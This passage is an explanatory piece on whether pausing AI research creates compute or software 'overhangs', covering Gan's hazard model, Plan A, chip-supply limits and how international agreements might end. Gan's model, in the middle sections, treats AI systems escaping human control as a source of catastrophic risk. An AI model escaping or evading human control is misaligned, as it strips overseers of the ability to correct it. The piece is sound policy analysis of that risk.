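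The evidence for the model is fairly limited. One part of it was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stayed the same while training compute varied. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in task length within the families, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that continued, a jump in computing power would produce a smaller gain than these figures suggest.

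Better software could make the jump larger, because a law that stops large training runs might still allow small experiments that improve algorithms. If a threefold improvement in algorithms took three years instead of the usual one, five years would still give a roughly sixfold improvement, more than the fourfold gain from cheaper chips. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as separate overhangs, and concludes that reducing one means increasing another. In its scenario where advanced AI arrives soon, pausing software improvements can greatly raise the maximum speed of AI's later progress, because more AI systems can do research at once when that progress starts.

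### How an early pause could lower risk

In Gan's model, an early pause while compute keeps growing can lower the risk of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. The risk comes from two sources. An AI system in use may escape human control at any time, so each month of use adds some risk. Training a stronger system also adds risk, but the amount depends on how much stronger the system is, not on how quickly the company gets there.

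His scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. It uses the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control at full speed, and places three quarters of that risk in the last three months. Surveys of AI researchers have reported medians of 5 to 10 percent.

A 12-month pause at the start adds a year with a fairly safe model. Meanwhile computing power quadruples, so the company later spends less time with the more dangerous models. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, H, from which the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Waiting adds 0.028 to H, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201:

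H = 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213

The probability falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk rises instead, because the company spends the year with a model that is already dangerous.

The result requires computing power to quadruple during the year. If spending on chips halved, as in the table's training pause, computing power would grow only about 1.3-fold in the first year. Using that growth rate for the first year and the old rate afterwards in Gan's formula lowers the probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Using no growth at all raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

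The assumption about speed is also doubtful. A company that trains stronger models twice as fast has half as long to test each one, so rushing probably does make each step more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that if it does, catching up after a pause could add risk, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

Using the pause for safety research makes a much larger difference in the model. If the company moves its capability research compute to safety for the first year and then develops at its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. After a year's growth, the original pace needs only an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, so the company can add chips without developing faster. But the result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan derived his value from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

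Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as Gan notes, that a later pause can be worth more than one at the start because stronger models may make safety research more productive. If that research became three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learned early on stopped applying to later models, Gan's best starting date for the pause would move to month nine.

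### Pauses, chip limits and how an agreement ends

A pause in one country would probably be short. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted, so a pause by the United States alone could last about that long. Chips become 1.3 to 1.5 times cheaper in a year, which equals at most about four months of normal growth. Additional chip purchases would matter more. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might stockpile training data during a pause and would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

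International agreements could last for years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research, while leaving current AI applications available. The chips running those applications would stay in use, and the reserve of chips would grow if companies kept adding more. The research ban would limit the reserve of unused software.

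Plan A would increase the reserve deliberately. It would halt software progress around 2030 but let computing power grow, because it considers larger models with human-readable reasoning safer than smaller ones without it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster. By that estimate, if the agreement collapsed in 2033, a year of such progress would take about two weeks. In 2040, it would take less than a day.

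Some of that arithmetic is hard to believe. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that a week-long experiment still takes a week, however many chips the researcher has. But squeezing a year of progress into a few months, rather than a day, would be bad enough.

Outside industries would supply little of this growth. A 100-fold increase in three years is nearly fivefold a year, and cheaper chips would contribute a factor of perhaps 1.5 a year. Spending would therefore have to more than triple every year, and gamers and phone buyers would have no reason to provide that money. A government that wanted a smaller reserve could limit purchases of AI chips without restricting sales of games consoles.

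*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends letting computing power grow under an agreement, provided governments prepare for the agreement to collapse. Under Plan A, the United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would do so, because it would lose its own data centres too and its leaders might hesitate for the few days that mattered.

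Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories first, and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy hardware that people had already paid for. The main drawbacks are that better software may be harder to make safe and that it leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. A hidden cluster would also give its owner a bigger advantage if everyone else had few chips.

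Limits on new factories would take effect slowly. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that factory policy matters over the next decade but not before 2028, so it would come too late if AI advanced very quickly. Existing factories could also switch from phone chips to AI chips. At AI's current share of TSMC's revenue, that could raise AI chip output by up to 2.5 times. Stopping sales of AI chips would work faster, because the stock would stop growing at once. With a fifth of the chips retiring each year, about half would be left after three years.

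Governments could also raise the limit on training gradually at the end of a pause. If they let the largest permitted training run double every six months, developers would take about 17 months to use a sevenfold reserve, and safety researchers could study the models in between. A gradual increase would not help if a government or company broke the agreement without warning. The number of chips already in data centres would then matter most.
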